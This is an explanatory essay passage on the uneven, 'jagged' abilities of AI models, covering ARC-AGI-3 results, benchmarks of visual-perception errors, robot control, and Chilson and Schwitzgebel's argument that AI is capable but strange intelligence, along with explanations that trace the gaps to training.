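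GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It expressed how each game worked as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. These results are stronger evidence of general ability than a high score on a knowledge test, because knowing many facts helps little in a game with unfamiliar rules. However, the games are turn-based and abstract, so they don't test whether a model can cope with a fast-changing physical setting such as a busy kitchen.

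Kelly and colleagues looked for weaknesses by writing 544 questions that are easy for people and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% on a stricter measure that required consistent success across families of four related questions.

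For the best models, occasional errors are enough to explain most of the drop to the lower figure, without a separate weakness. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and its errors are unrelated, it will answer four in a row correctly 89% of the time (0.97⁴). These errors still matter in practice, because a long job may contain hundreds of easy steps.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but this share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the questions involved pictures. The more informative result is that extra reasoning time helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols. If a model misreads a picture at the start, reasoning for longer may not correct the error.

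*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models at intuitive visual tasks. Of these failures, 53% were errors in perceiving what the picture showed, 41% were errors in inferring what it implied, and 5% were errors in abstract reasoning. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses across models, using 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. The mistakes are too similar to be independent accidents and probably share a cause, such as similar training data or similar ways of processing images.

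Haznitrama and colleagues separated vision from reasoning more directly. In one of their tests, the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes and has to avoid boxes already known to be empty. GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only pictures of the boxes, and 0.99 when the same pictures came with text. The text added no information about where the tokens might be, so the model could evidently follow the logic of the search once it had the facts in words. Eleven people did about equally well with either format. They mainly struggled to remember earlier moves, and their scores rose when they could see a record of them. The models always had that record but still made mistakes in using it.

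AI systems are also weak at controlling a body. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Some of these failures may come from the robots' hands, motors or sensors rather than their software.

How well a model controls a robot also depends on how researchers connect the two. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly, but could complete tasks such as navigating and handling objects when they supervised a separate program already trained to control movement. People likewise move without consciously directing each muscle. A poor score may therefore show that a model lacks practised movement skills, even if it understands the task and can plan it.

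### Capable but strange

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that we should expect profiles like these. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general if it works for a wider range of goals and environments. They call AI "strange" because it combines abilities far beyond ours with mistakes that few people would make.

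Programs that label images recognise objects by a different method from people, and they fail in different cases. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no change, yet the program gives it an absurd label. Critics have taken this as proof that the program never learned what the objects were. But Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that such programs were responding consistently to features that were present in the images but invisible to people.

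Human vision also fails in odd ways. In a common optical illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after we measure them. This mistake doesn't show that people lack general intelligence. Similarly, a model that miscounts coffee mugs may still be able to achieve a very wide range of goals.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the argument to high scores too. Language models can do better than the average person on IQ tests. People who solve these puzzles well may also have many other abilities, but a machine could solve the puzzles without having those abilities.

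They also deny that we can rank all minds on a single scale, because nobody knows how much each ability should count. Suppose an AI scores 90 for mathematics and 30 for household work, while a person scores 50 and 80. The AI comes out ahead by 70 to 60 if mathematics counts for two-thirds of the total, but the person comes out ahead by 70 to 50 if it counts for one-third.

This argument is convincing when each of two systems is better than the other at some things, as is the case with people and AI. It matters less when one system is better at everything, because the ranking is then the same however the abilities are weighted. A new version of a language model is often better than the last at almost everything, which is partly why the general factor across models is so strong. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner's claim that different human abilities are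 only weakly related, which is hard to reconcile with the positive manifold. But their main argument doesn't need that claim, because AI abilities might be related in a different way even if human abilities were closely related.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel say only that a bizarre mistake on one task, or a small range of tasks, is not enough to refute general intelligence. By their definition, a system is still less general if its failures rule out a wide range of goals. The best models' errors in "Humanity's First Exam" rule out few goals, since the models usually get the same questions right. Poor control of a body is a more serious limit, because people need good control for cooking, repairs, nursing and much else.

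### What the gaps say about training

AI abilities are uneven in some of the ways we would expect if ability follows the demands of training. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. But children spend those years looking at things, picking them up and moving around, and their ancestors' survival depended on doing so. Language models are strong with words and symbols, where their training was richest, and weaker in sight and movement. Text describes kitchens in detail, but a model can predict most of it without knowing how to grip a wet plate.

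A small experiment suggests how gaps can arise even in a skill that training requires. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) trained a network to predict a sequence of boards, each containing records that added up to five totals. The next board depended on only one of these totals and a condition carried over from earlier boards. In learning to predict, the network also learned to work out the totals, but only patchily, and those gaps explained some of its prediction errors. The skill may have remained incomplete because the other four totals didn't directly affect the prediction.

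If this also happens in larger systems, abilities that emerge as by-products of predicting text could be broad but have many gaps. A network would learn the parts of a skill that often improve its predictions and could miss those that seldom do. However, the experiment used an artificial task, and the explanation covers only some of the network's failures.

Gaps between abilities can have other causes. Seeing and moving may be harder to learn than mathematics, even with equal training. Developers can also check mathematical answers automatically and reward correct ones millions of times, whereas practice with a physical robot is slow. The way a model receives images may also lose details that more training on text couldn't restore. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from an uneven profile alone, but they could learn more by training models of the same size on different proportions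 of text, images and movement. If more visual training improved only vision, that would be evidence that each ability has to be trained separately. If it also improved planning about objects described in words, some of the benefit would be general.

The tests also make AI look more uneven than people. "HumanSightBench" and "Humanity's First Exam" consist of tasks chosen because people find them easy. A test of tasks that are easy for computers, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers or recalling the exact wording of a long document, would show equally strange gaps in human ability. So AI's unevenness is not evidence that its abilities are narrow, or that varied training failed to produce general ability.

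Breadth and evenness of ability may have different causes. As Karpathy argued, most AI training penalises gaps in ability less than natural selection does. Varied training may be enough to make a system good at many things, but removing its weak points may require training in which one serious failure can cancel success everywhere else.
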